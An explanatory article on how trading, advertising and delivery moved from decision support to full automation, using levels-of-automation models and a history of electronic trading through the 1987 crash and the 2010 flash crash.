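# From decision support to full automation in trading, advertising and logistics, and what it suggests about AI agents

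## What is the difference between a system that advises and one that acts alone?

Decision support software informs or recommends, while a person decides and acts. Fully automated software makes and carries out a given kind of decision without a person approving each case. For example, a weather forecast on a farmer's phone is decision support, while a sprinkler that switches itself on when the soil dries out is full automation.

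Over roughly the past half century, trading, advertising and logistics moved a large part of their everyday decisions from decision support to full automation. In financial trading, programs now place orders that traders once shouted across a floor or gave by telephone. In advertising, programs buy the space on a web page while the page loads. In logistics, programs plan routes and assign deliveries to drivers. People have recently begun to give similar authority to AI agents, systems built on a general-purpose AI model that are given a goal and use tools to carry out a series of actions toward it. Delegation means giving a system the authority to act on one's behalf within stated limits, and the three industries have a long record of it.

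### Ten levels of automation

The standard vocabulary for degrees of automation comes from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the ways a person on the surface could control a vehicle on the seabed. No robot could yet do such work entirely by itself, so they set out ten ways to share it between operator and computer. Most later writers use the condensed list below.

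| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the person |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks |
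| 9 | Acts, and reports only when the program selects the case for reporting |
| 10 | Acts, and takes no account of the person |

Suppose an app keeps a household supplied with coffee. At level 4, it tells the household that the coffee will run out on Thursday and recommends a particular one-kilogram bag as the best buy, but somebody still has to go and get it. At level 5, it fills a basket and places the order only if somebody presses a button. At level 6, it tells the household that it will place the order at six o'clock unless somebody cancels. At level 7, it orders the bag without asking and then tells the household the price.

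The same bag of coffee may well arrive in all four cases. But if nobody looks at the phone, the household runs out of coffee at levels 4 and 5, while at levels 6 and 7 the coffee arrives and the household is charged for it. This is the difference between human approval and human supervision. Under approval, nothing happens to a case until a person says yes to it, whereas under supervision the software works through the cases while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Designers also call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". A supervisor can override the software by rejecting, changing or stopping what it has decided, but only if they notice the problem in time.

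Level 5 is a borderline case because a person decides and the software acts. In *Automation as alien* (2014), Thomas Sheridan counted tools at levels 2 to 5 as decision support when discussing air traffic control. On the definitions above, full automation starts at level 6, where the software acts unless the person objects.

Having a person supervise an automated system is a compromise between advice and full automation, but it is hard to do well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with the human operator rather than remove them, especially when designers leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, puts the limit for sustained, focused watching at about 20 to 30 minutes. Supervisors also may not know what the machine is doing. Sheridan gives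 the example of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which hit the seawall at San Francisco airport in 2013 after a pilot's own inputs put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three people watching the instruments noticed the change. Sheridan also points out that people who switch the automation off and take over by hand need time to work out what has gone wrong, sometimes far more than the designers allowed for.

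Requiring a person's approval also has weaknesses. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) ask whether a program that only supplies the options really has less power than one that picks among them. If the program filters the list and the person has no other way to learn what was on it, the program has made most of the choice before the person sees anything. A household that is only ever shown three brands of coffee is in that position, even if it approves every purchase. Approval requirements also tend not to last once there are many small cases.

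Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a ladder. The original three-page table had one column for the human's part and one for the computer's, with arrows showing dependencies between steps. The condensed list keeps only the computer's part. They also point out that the original title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers applied it to whole systems, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". His 2014 version has nine levels.

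Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Johnson and colleagues show this with the driverless cars that competed in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Some entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, so they were autonomous only if the task was road-following rather than city driving. A description of a system as "fully automated" should therefore name the decision that is automated. If a fund manager chooses which shares to buy and a program decides when to buy each small batch, the timing is fully automated but the choice of shares is not.

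### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level, so the model can be used to describe which parts of a task software has taken over.

In the coffee example, a sensor under the jar gathers the information by weighing what is left. A program analyses it by calculating that 300 grams, at 40 grams a day, will last seven and a half days. Choosing means picking a brand, a size and a shop, and carrying out the choice means placing the order and paying. A household could automate the weighing and the arithmetic completely, accept a recommendation on the brand, and still walk to the shop to buy the coffee.

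The three industries divide up in the same way. The table shows a typical arrangement in each where automation has gone far.

| Industry | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Software collects prices | Software looks for patterns and estimates costs | Software sets the time, price and size of an order | Software sends the order |
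| Advertising | Software collects data on the page and the viewer | Software estimates the chance of a click or a sale | Software sets a bid | Software submits the bid and places the winning ad |
| Delivery | Software collects orders and vehicle positions | Software estimates travel times | Software assigns the jobs and orders the stops | A person usually drives and hands over the parcel |

In trading, software took over both choosing and acting, while in delivery it chooses and a person still drives, which reverses the old idea of the machine as the worker's tool. Cummings's explanation is that planning a path follows rules, which suits a computer, whereas driving depends on sensing a changeable world, and in 2014 computer vision was far behind human sight. Driverless vehicles have improved a great deal since then. Her caution about planning still applies more closely. A route planner finds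 the quickest path based on the data it has, and an accident or storm missing from that data can make the path slow or impossible.

The four functions are also less separate than the columns suggest. Johnson and colleagues criticize the model for labeling the parts but neglecting how they depend on one another. A driver following a route can see that the road is flooded, but a dispatcher who never gets the driver's report will keep sending vans there. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warn that automation changes people's work rather than just removing some of it.

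### Order books, ad auctions and dispatchers

In trading, an order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain amount of something, such as a company's shares, often with a limit on the price. An order book is the list of orders still waiting for a match. *Electronic trading in fixed income markets* (2016), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, describes how bids to buy and offers to sell wait in a queue and the system executes them in a set order of priority.

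Suppose the order book shows 200 shares for sale at $10.02 and another 300 at $10.03, while the highest bid is $10.00. Someone who wants 400 shares immediately buys 200 at each price and pays $10.025 per share on average. A larger order would have a higher average price. Liquidity is the ease of trading quickly without moving the price much, and this book is not very liquid. Large investors therefore use execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into small ones and decide when and where to send them.

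A market maker is a firm or person that stands ready to buy and to sell. In the example, a market maker bidding $10.00 and offering at $10.02 earns two cents on every share it buys from one customer and sells to another. It loses money if the price drops while it holds the shares. Some markets have no order book. Bond dealers, the market makers for government and company debt, traditionally worked by telephone. A customer rang one or more of them and asked for a price. BIS calls this a quote-driven market, because the prices come in answer to a request. A market with an order book is order-driven, because the prices are there before anyone asks.

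The unit of sale in advertising is the impression, which is one showing of one advertisement to one person. When a reader opens a news page with an empty ad slot, an auction can sell that impression before the page finishes loading. In this process, called real-time bidding, programs submit bids for different advertisers, and in the simplest version the highest bid wins. Prices are quoted per thousand impressions, so a bid of $5 offers half a cent for one showing. It would not make sense for an employee to approve each half-cent purchase, and there would be no time to ask.

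A dispatcher decides which driver or vehicle does which job, and in what order. For example, when a new pickup comes in, one driver may be five minutes away with two deliveries on board, while another is empty but fifteen minutes away. Sending the nearer driver may make two customers late, but sending the other makes the new customer wait longer. A dispatcher, whether a person or a program, makes many such choices, and each one affects the next.

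### What the published shares count

People usually measure automation as a percentage, such as the share of trading that is electronic or the share of advertising that is programmatic. These percentages count different things, and some are very weak evidence of whether a person made the decision.

Electronic trading is the broadest of the trading measures. The BIS definition includes trades that two people negotiate by voice and then execute and settle electronically. The decision in such a trade could be at level 1 on the scale.

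Algorithmic trading is narrower. European Union law defines it as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as whether to start it, or its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Software that only chooses which exchange to send an order to does not count. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, clarified in 2022 that automatically slicing an order before execution does count. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) excludes tools that only inform a trader of an opportunity, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. It includes orders shaped by an algorithm, even if a trader must authorise them before they go to market. The legal definition therefore begins at level 5.

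In the same briefing, ESMA remarks that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. This is good evidence that software shapes nearly all professional orders in Europe, but weaker evidence that people have left the process. ESMA also notes that many firms rely on human intervention to control their trading and its risks.

Other writers draw the line elsewhere. *Hanging up the phone* (2016), an article in the BIS's quarterly review, uses "automated trading" only for orders and decisions that computers make without human intervention. High-frequency trading is a subset that holds positions very briefly and depends on speed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a legal definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* in its handbook that is stricter about equipment and behaviour. It requires infrastructure that cuts delays, a system that acts without human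 intervention on individual orders, and a high rate of messages during the day.

An invented market of 100 trades shows how far the measures can drift apart:

- People agree 40 of the trades by telephone, then execute and settle them electronically.
- In 25, a trader picks the price and the quantity on a screen.
- In 20, an algorithm sets the price and the timing, and a trader authorises the order.
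- Programs make the other 15 with no human involvement, 5 of them at very high speed.

This market is 100 percent electronic by the BIS definition, 35 percent algorithmic by ESMA's, 15 percent automated by the one in *Hanging up the phone*, and 5 percent high-frequency. These shares also depend on whether they are measured in orders or in value traded. High-frequency firms send and cancel many orders, so their share of all orders can be much larger than their share of the value traded.

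Advertising has the same problem, because one term covers different divisions of work between people and software. Programmatic advertising is the buying and selling of advertisements by software, by auction or at agreed prices. If a car maker's buyer and a newspaper's sales manager negotiate the price of a million impressions and software then delivers the ads, the whole sum counts as programmatic. In that case people make the decision and software carries it out, whereas in delivery the software plans the routes and people drive them. Delivery figures can mislead too, because a survey of how many firms own routing software counts a depot whose dispatchers rewrite half the routes each morning the same as one whose drivers follow the screen.

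## How did trading move from advice to automatic execution, and what drove it?

Share trading moved to full automation one function at a time. Computers first carried orders to the people who handled them. Later they matched buyers with sellers, split large orders into small ones and set the prices at which market makers traded.

### From the trading floor to a typing robot

Before automation, several people handled an order to buy shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). According to a book from the National Academies, the order reached a booth on the floor by telephone or printer, and a floor broker carried it to the post where that company's shares traded. Other brokers waited there, along with the specialist, the exchange member in charge of trading in those shares.

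In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders to the specialist electronically, through its Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT). Its successor, Super DOT, took orders of up to 2,000 shares from 1984 and handled 90 percent of the exchange's volume fifteen years later, according to *Transformation & Regulation*, a history by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Historical Society. Brokers no longer had to walk these orders to the specialist, but the specialist still decided how to execute them. As the economist Larry Harris put it, "the specialists still had to basically press the button".

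The technology to go further already existed. Toronto's exchange had matched orders by computer since 1977. In 1978 the NYSE joined an electronic link with its smaller rivals, but the link printed each order on paper for a specialist to execute. Bill Lupien, who had suggested the link, recalled that the exchanges could have automated execution and that the NYSE "didn't want to". The NYSE's floor brokers and specialists owned the exchange and welcomed technology that left their position intact. In 1980 the NYSE's chairman, Mil Batten, insisted that its systems respected "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions".

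By 1977 Thomas Peterffy, an options trader in New York, had a computer model that worked out which options were too cheap or too expensive. An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price up to a fixed date. Traders still bought and sold options by shouting in a pit, so Peterffy used the computer for decision support. He carried binders of printouts to the floor and later gave employees tablet computers, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down* (2012).

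In 1987 Peterffy's firm automated its trading on Nasdaq, a share market with no floor, where dealers typed orders into a terminal. His engineers wired a terminal to a computer that chose the trades and sent the orders without a human trader. A Nasdaq official objected that under the rules orders had to be entered through the keyboard, and gave the firm a week to comply. The engineers then built a robot with rubber fingers that typed the orders, which satisfied the rule.

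*Thomas Peterffy*, a short biography from CFA Society New York, an association of investment professionals, puts the change earlier. It dates Peterffy's first automated options trading to about 1982 and his complete automated market-making system for shares, options and futures to 1986. By either account, at least one firm had automated its trading decisions years before the 1990s, when exchanges began letting customers connect their computers directly.

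### Networks that matched orders

In December 1984, Nasdaq began to execute customers' small orders automatically at prices that dealers had already posted. Dealers still chose their prices, but the software committed them to the trades.

Electronic communication networks (ECNs) let buyers and sellers trade without a dealer between them. A subscriber entered an order with a price limit, the network showed it to the other subscribers, and the software executed it when a matching order arrived. Buyer and seller usually didn't learn each other's names. People or their programs still chose the share, quantity and price, and the network only matched their orders by fixed rules.

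The SEC's *Electronic Communication Networks and After-Hours Trading* (2000) reports that ECNs handled 13 percent of the share volume in Nasdaq stocks in 1993 and about 30 percent by 2000. In stocks listed on exchanges such as the NYSE, they handled only about 3 percent in 2000. The nine ECNs then operating had links to Nasdaq but none to the exchanges.

Two sets of SEC rules brought ECNs into the public market. In the mid-1990s some market makers were posting better prices on these private networks than they showed to the public, so small investors paid more than they needed to. The Order Handling Rules of 1996 made market makers show the better price publicly or use a network that did so, and the gap between bids and offers narrowed sharply. Regulation ATS, adopted in 1998, required a network with 5 percent of the trading in a stock to display its best orders publicly, and one with 20 percent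 to meet standards for capacity, security and fair access. A program could now find a price and trade on it without a person at the other end having to respond.

### Programs that split large orders

If other traders learn that a pension fund wants 30,000 shares of IBM, they raise their prices before the fund has finished buying. To avoid this, the fund might once have paid a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy small amounts over the day, using the broker's own judgment (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*). As trading became electronic, a computer program could do the same job more cheaply.

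Execution algorithms split an order, which traders call the parent order, into smaller child orders. According to the BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), the earliest algorithms sent equal child orders at regular intervals, and later ones respond to changing prices and volumes.

To judge the result, a fund needs something to compare its price with. One common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of every share that anyone traded during the period:

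VWAP = Σ(pᵢ × vᵢ) / Σvᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of trade i and vᵢ is the number of shares in it. If 100 shares trade at $10 and 300 at $11, the VWAP is $10.75.

The other common measure is the implementation shortfall, a name that André Perold introduced in 1988. It compares the real result with an imaginary one in which the fund trades its whole order, free of charge, at the price it saw when it decided. Hasbrouck (2018) gives an example in a set of lecture slides. On paper a strategy buys a share at $22 and sells it at $24, a profit of $2.00. In practice it buys at $22.10 and sells at $23.80, a profit of $1.70, so the shortfall is 30 cents. For a purchase of Q shares, the formula is:

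Shortfall = Σqⱼ(pⱼ − P₀) + (Q − Σqⱼ)(P₁ − P₀) + fees

P₀ is the price when the decision is made, and P₁ is the price at the end of the period. The program buys qⱼ shares at price pⱼ in child order j. The first term is the extra cost of the shares it bought. The second is the gain the fund missed on the shares it failed to buy.

Suppose a fund decides to buy 100,000 shares when the price is $50.00, and the order book holds 2,500 shares for sale at each one-cent step above that. If the fund buys them all at once, it pays up to $50.40 a share and $50.205 on average, or $20,500 more in total than at $50.00.

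Instead, the trader chooses a program that buys in proportion to the market's usual volume through the day. The order is 5 percent of the about 2 million shares that trade on a normal day. The program buys more at the start and the end, when trading is busiest and its orders stand out least.

| Period | Usual share of the day's volume | Shares the program buys | Market's average price | Program's average price |
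|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30–10:30 | 25% | 25,000 | $50.04 | $50.05 |
| 10:30–12:00 | 20% | 20,000 | $50.12 | $50.13 |
| 12:00–14:00 | 15% | 15,000 | $50.08 | $50.09 |
| 14:00–15:00 | 15% | 15,000 | $50.16 | $50.17 |
| 15:00–16:00 | 25% | 25,000 | $50.20 | $50.21 |

In the first hour the program sends 100 child orders of about 250 shares each, varying their size and timing so that other traders cannot easily spot a pattern. For each order, it can either post a bid, which is cheaper but may not attract a seller, or buy immediately at the lowest price on offer.

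If the market's volume follows its usual pattern, the day's VWAP is $50.12. The program paid an average of $50.13, one cent a share more than the market, or $1,000 in total. The shortfall is larger, at $13,500. The fund paid 13 cents a share more than the price when it decided to buy, which comes to $13,000, and a fee of half a cent a share adds $500.

A result can also look better by one measure and worse by the other. Suppose the trader had told the program never to pay more than $50.18, and the price stayed above that limit throughout the last hour and closed at $50.25. The program would have bought only 75,000 shares, at an average of about $50.10, more than a cent below the VWAP. But the fund would have missed a 25-cent rise on the other 25,000 shares, and its shortfall, including fees, would have grown to $14,375. *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry*, a Boston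 College working paper sent to the SEC, makes the general point that VWAP suits judging how well somebody executed an order, while shortfall suits judging what an investment strategy costs to carry out.

No setting of the program avoids the trade-off that BIS calls the "execution trilemma". A trader wants to move the price as little as possible with its own trades, avoid the risk that the market moves before the order is finished, and be sure of finishing. Trading slowly helps with the first aim but hurts the second, and a strict price limit may leave the order unfinished. When a fund asks a dealer for a single price on the whole order, the dealer takes on the risk of market moves and charges for it. When the fund uses an execution algorithm, it bears that risk itself until the order is filled.

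In this arrangement the fund manager chooses which share to trade and how much. The trader chooses the program, the hours and the price limit, and can stop the order partway. The program chooses the time, size, price and often the trading venue of each child order, and nobody approves these orders one by one.

Hendershott and colleagues cite an estimate that trading algorithms of all kinds accounted for about a third of US trading volume in 2007, up from close to zero some ten years earlier. Execution algorithms reached the currency market in the early 2000s, and by 2020 BIS estimated that they handled 10 to 20 percent of spot trading (the direct exchange of one currency for another), or about $200 billion to $400 billion a day.

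### Automatic quotes and automated market makers

A market maker's main job is to keep its prices up to date. If it offers shares at $10.02 and news arrives that makes them worth $10.10, any faster trader can buy at the old price, and the market maker loses eight cents a share. To cover such losses, it charges everybody a wider spread, the gap between its bid and its offer. A market maker whose program withdraws the old offer in time can afford a narrower spread.

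By the mid-2000s, algorithmic trading and liquidity had both been increasing for years, but it was unclear whether one caused the other. A 2003 change at the NYSE let three economists test this. Until then, specialists had published the best bid and offer for each stock by hand, with clerks who barely kept up with the typing. New software called autoquote published the best prices whenever the order book changed. Specialists could still post prices by hand and still executed most trades manually, but trading programs could now see the current best prices almost immediately.

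The exchange switched its stocks to autoquote in stages. It began with six large, active stocks on January 29, 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months and switched the rest on May 27. This created a natural experiment, because until May 27 researchers could compare stocks that had autoquote with stocks still without it. The exchange set the order in late 2002, so it could not have been reacting to that spring's trading.

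*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) covered 1,082 stocks. In the most active fifth, electronic messages rose by about 50 percent as autoquote arrived, an increase too large for manual order entry to explain. For the largest companies, a draft of the paper reported that the quoted half-spread, which is half the gap between the bid and offer prices, fell by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), against an average of 5.31. The half-spread that investors actually paid fell by 0.17 basis points. The number of shares available at the best price also fell, but proportionally much less than the spread. The published paper concluded that algorithmic trading improves liquidity, particularly for large stocks.

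The draft found no reliable effect for smaller companies. For large and medium-sized companies, liquidity suppliers earned more per trade after autoquote, because they lost much less to better-informed traders. This was a surprise, since programs had been expected to compete away market makers' income. Specialists took part in a smaller share of the trading in the largest stocks, so the gain probably went to firms with programs.

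This is strong evidence that giving programs faster information narrowed spreads in large US stocks. But it comes from a few months of rising share prices, so it cannot show how automated market makers behave in a panic such as the flash crash of May 2010.

*Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010) concludes that electronic firms, which trade using software, replaced most traditional dealers by lowering the cost of trading. Knight Capital, an electronic market maker, commissioned the study, but the three professors kept control of its content.

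### Smaller price steps, more venues and cheaper labour

US share prices once moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, then a sixteenth, and since 2001 one cent. A market maker who bought and sold 10,000 shares could earn $1,250 on a spread of an eighth, but only $100 on a spread of one cent. A person who watched a few stocks could make a living on the old spread but hardly on the new one, while a program could make up the difference by trading thousands of stocks at once. The one-cent step also spread the waiting orders over many more prices, so fewer shares were available at each price and large investors had to split their orders into smaller pieces. Angel and colleagues report that the average trade on the NYSE was about 300 shares by the end of 2009, half of what it had been five years earlier.

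Trading also split across more venues. US rules had long barred a market from trading at a worse price than another market displayed. This protection covered even quotes that a person had to fill by hand, so a fast electronic market could end up waiting for a specialist. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, ended the protection for manual quotes. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) calls this an important reason the NYSE began to offer fully automated access to its prices.

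The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which had protected its floor for thirty years, then lost most of the trading in its own listed stocks. Its share of that volume fell from 79.1 percent in January 2005 to 25.1 percent in October 2009, while its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. Some of the volume went to rival exchanges and some to brokers and private venues, whose share of trading in NYSE-listed stocks rose from 13.0 percent in February 2005 to 34.6 percent in February 2014, according to SEC figures reported by The National Law Review. In *Market Evolution*, Bhasin (2014) counted 13 venues for US shares. A trader cannot compare 13 order books by hand before each purchase of 250 shares, so firms used programs called smart order routers to choose the venue. BIS describes a similar pattern in currency trading, where algorithms helped traders cope with many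 venues and also encouraged more venues to open.

Trading in smaller pieces across more venues raised the labour cost of each share traded. The order in the worked example needs about 400 child orders, so a person handling one a minute would not finish in a trading day of six and a half hours. Rosenthal (2009), in *Performance Metrics for Algorithmic Traders*, gives this as the reason for automation: splitting an order reduces its effect on the price, but handling many small orders is cumbersome. Angel and colleagues add that electronic systems hide a large order more reliably than floor brokers did, and at much lower cost.

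A trading program costs a lot to build but very little to reuse, so Hendershott and colleagues expected firms to automate first where trading was heaviest. This fits the greater use of algorithms in large stocks at the time. In Europe, regulation gave firms another reason to automate. Investment firms must show that they seek the best available result for their clients, and BIS found that many users of currency algorithms rely on the algorithms' records to do this.

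### The race for speed

Once some firms traded by program, their rivals had to match their speed. The clearest example involves the E-mini S&P 500 and SPY, which track the same 500 large US companies. The E-mini is a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and SPY is a fund whose shares trade like a company's. Their prices move together over a minute or an hour, but not over a thousandth of a second. When the E-mini rises, SPY briefly stays at its old price, and the first program to buy SPY and sell the E-mini makes an almost riskless profit.

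Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured these gaps with exchange data recorded to the millisecond. As firms became faster, the typical gap went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but it stayed just as profitable, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. Extra speed mostly determined which firm made the profit.

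Budish and colleagues blame the design of the market. An order book processes orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so a firm that is only slightly faster than its rivals can take the whole profit. They propose collecting all orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second and executing them together at a single price. A firm that is one millisecond faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond of the interval, or about one time in a hundred.

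Peterffy came to a similar view. In the 2012 radio report he credited automation with making shares much cheaper to buy and sell, but argued that shaving three milliseconds off an order has "absolutely no social value", and wanted rules to slow trading down. Angel and colleagues warned that badly designed rules against electronic market makers would make markets worse. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2003 experiment measured the benefit of replacing clerks who could not keep up, while the study of the speed race measured what firms gained by going from a tenth of a second to less than a hundredth. Automation can bring large benefits at first and then very small ones, and firms may still have to pay for each improvement because their competitors do.

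The race also rules out human approval, because nobody can read and approve a trade in 7 milliseconds, or even in 97. A firm that wants these trades has to set the limits in advance and let the program act.

### Where people remained

Automation went furthest in heavily traded, standardized products. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2019), Haynes and Roberts, two economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, sorted trades on the large exchange group CME by how the orders originated. Their table compares two periods of two years, each running from November to October.

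| Type of futures | Automated, 2014–2016 | Automated, 2016–2018 | Entered by hand, 2016–2018 | Not electronic, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 25.3% | 3.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 29.4% | 3.0% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 26.7% | 6.8% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | 41.3% | 3.2% |

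Automation varied widely within the broad groups. Computers originated 22.9 percent of the volume in dairy futures and none in electricity futures, which traded entirely outside the electronic system. Some markets also became more manual. One was the E-mini Nasdaq 100, a future on an index of mostly technology companies, whose volume grew from 134 million contracts to 176 million while this happened.

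People also kept a larger role in some types of trade within a single product. In the E-mini S&P 500, automated systems accounted for 77 percent of the volume in outright trades, which involve a single contract, but only 32 percent in spread trades, which combine two or more. For example, an investor who holds a contract that expires in June and wants to stay invested can sell it and buy the September contract in one spread trade. The price difference between the two contracts moves much less than either price alone, so speed matters less.

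These figures count how orders entered the market, so an order from an execution algorithm counts as automated even if people decided to place it. Data on holding periods give some indication of whether people or programs made the decisions. Haynes and Roberts found that large automated traders in many products closed half of their volume in much less than a day, often within a minute, while manual traders generally held positions far longer. When positions lasted only a minute, programs were almost certainly choosing the trades as well as executing them.

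The currency market shows that the move to electronic trading can stop partway. According to the BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), 59 percent of trading was electronic in April 2025, virtually unchanged from 2022. Lambert's *A More Electronic FX Market?* (2025) reports an electronic share of 71 percent for spot trades and 56 percent for swaps, which exchange two currencies and later reverse the exchange. Forwards, which fix an exchange rate for a later date, were also at 56 percent, down from about 63 percent in 2022, and options were at 27 percent. The spot share rose from about 55 percent in 2010 to about 70 percent in 2019 and has barely changed since.

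According to BIS, voice trading survives because customers use it for large spot trades that might otherwise move the price, and for contracts with unusual terms. Forwards and swaps are also harder to trade anonymously, because each side relies on the other to pay later and wants to know who it is dealing with. Anonymous platforms are still working on this problem.

Lambert adds that people like to pick up the phone when markets get very busy, and US tariff announcements made April 2025 turbulent. But BIS found that the use of execution algorithms rose sharply in March 2020, when the pandemic pushed currency volatility to its highest level in years.

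## What failed when trading programs acted alone, and which controls followed?

Selling by formula deepened a crash in October 1987, when people still supervised almost all trading. On October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Its largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8 percent.

### The formulas of October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate the fall, traced its start to ordinary bad news about a large trade deficit and a tax proposal in the preceding days. It put much of the blame for what followed on a few institutions that used portfolio insurance.

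Under portfolio insurance, a fund sells shares as prices fall to limit its losses. In one simple version, a fund worth $100 million that wants to keep at least $90 million holds five times the difference, or $50 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall 10 percent, its shares are worth $45 million and the whole fund is worth $95 million. The difference is now $5 million, so the fund should hold only $25 million in shares and must sell $20 million at the lower prices.

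One fund can do this without harm, but when many large funds follow similar rules, each one's selling lowers prices and forces the others to sell more, in what is called a cascade. On that Monday, portfolio insurers sold share-index futures equivalent to about $4 billion of stock, over 40 percent of futures volume excluding trades by market makers on the floor. Their selling pushed futures well below the price of the shares, so other firms bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold the shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market.

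A formula set the size of these sales, but traders still had to place the orders, as at level 4 on the scale of automation. Financial History (2018), a magazine, reports that the trader at the firm that invented the strategy, with a telephone receiver in each hand, told Hayne Leland, one of the partners, that he was getting behind. The strategy required him to sell even more, but he said, "I think the market would go to zero if I did that", and Leland told him not to.

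The task force estimated that the insurers' formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over those few days, and that the insurers sold only a small fraction of that on Monday. Some of the shortfall came from decisions like Leland's, and some probably from the difficulty of selling so much so quickly. Neither would have held back a program connected directly to the market with no limits.

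Others gave portfolio insurance a smaller role. The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) attributed the fall to an unprecedented change in investors' perceptions and denied that trading strategies had started it. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* estimates that portfolio insurance made up 12 to 24 percent of the selling side in S&P 500 futures. This is lower than the task force's figure, but the two use different totals and are not directly comparable. The CFTC's view is also compatible with a milder version of the task force's, in which bad news started the fall and the formulas made it worse.

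On Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) suspended trading in share-index futures at 12:15 p.m., an early test of a trading halt. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. The market began a lasting recovery that afternoon, when large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The task force recommended circuit breakers, rules that halt or limit trading when prices move too far, and US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988.

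### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes. The best-known one hit US markets on May 6, 2010, when investors were already worried about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent, and orders to buy the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract, had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

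At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The timeline below follows FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarizes the joint report that SEC and CFTC staff published that September.

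| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, longer-term buyers and arbitrage firms buy the contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent. |
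| 2:45:28 | Only $58 million of buy orders remain. CME's software pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise. |
| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company that traded at $39.98 three minutes earlier, sell for one cent. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes its sale. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its earlier price. |

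The pause came from a safeguard that CME calls Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. If a wave of these orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, the system stops matching trades. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and that the market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts the day. The five seconds gave buyers time to arrive, and the auction set a single price from all the waiting orders.

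The fall in individual shares was worse and lasted longer. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to shut down after extreme price moves. Their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned to manual trading, but could handle only a few companies' shares that way. Others stopped bidding.

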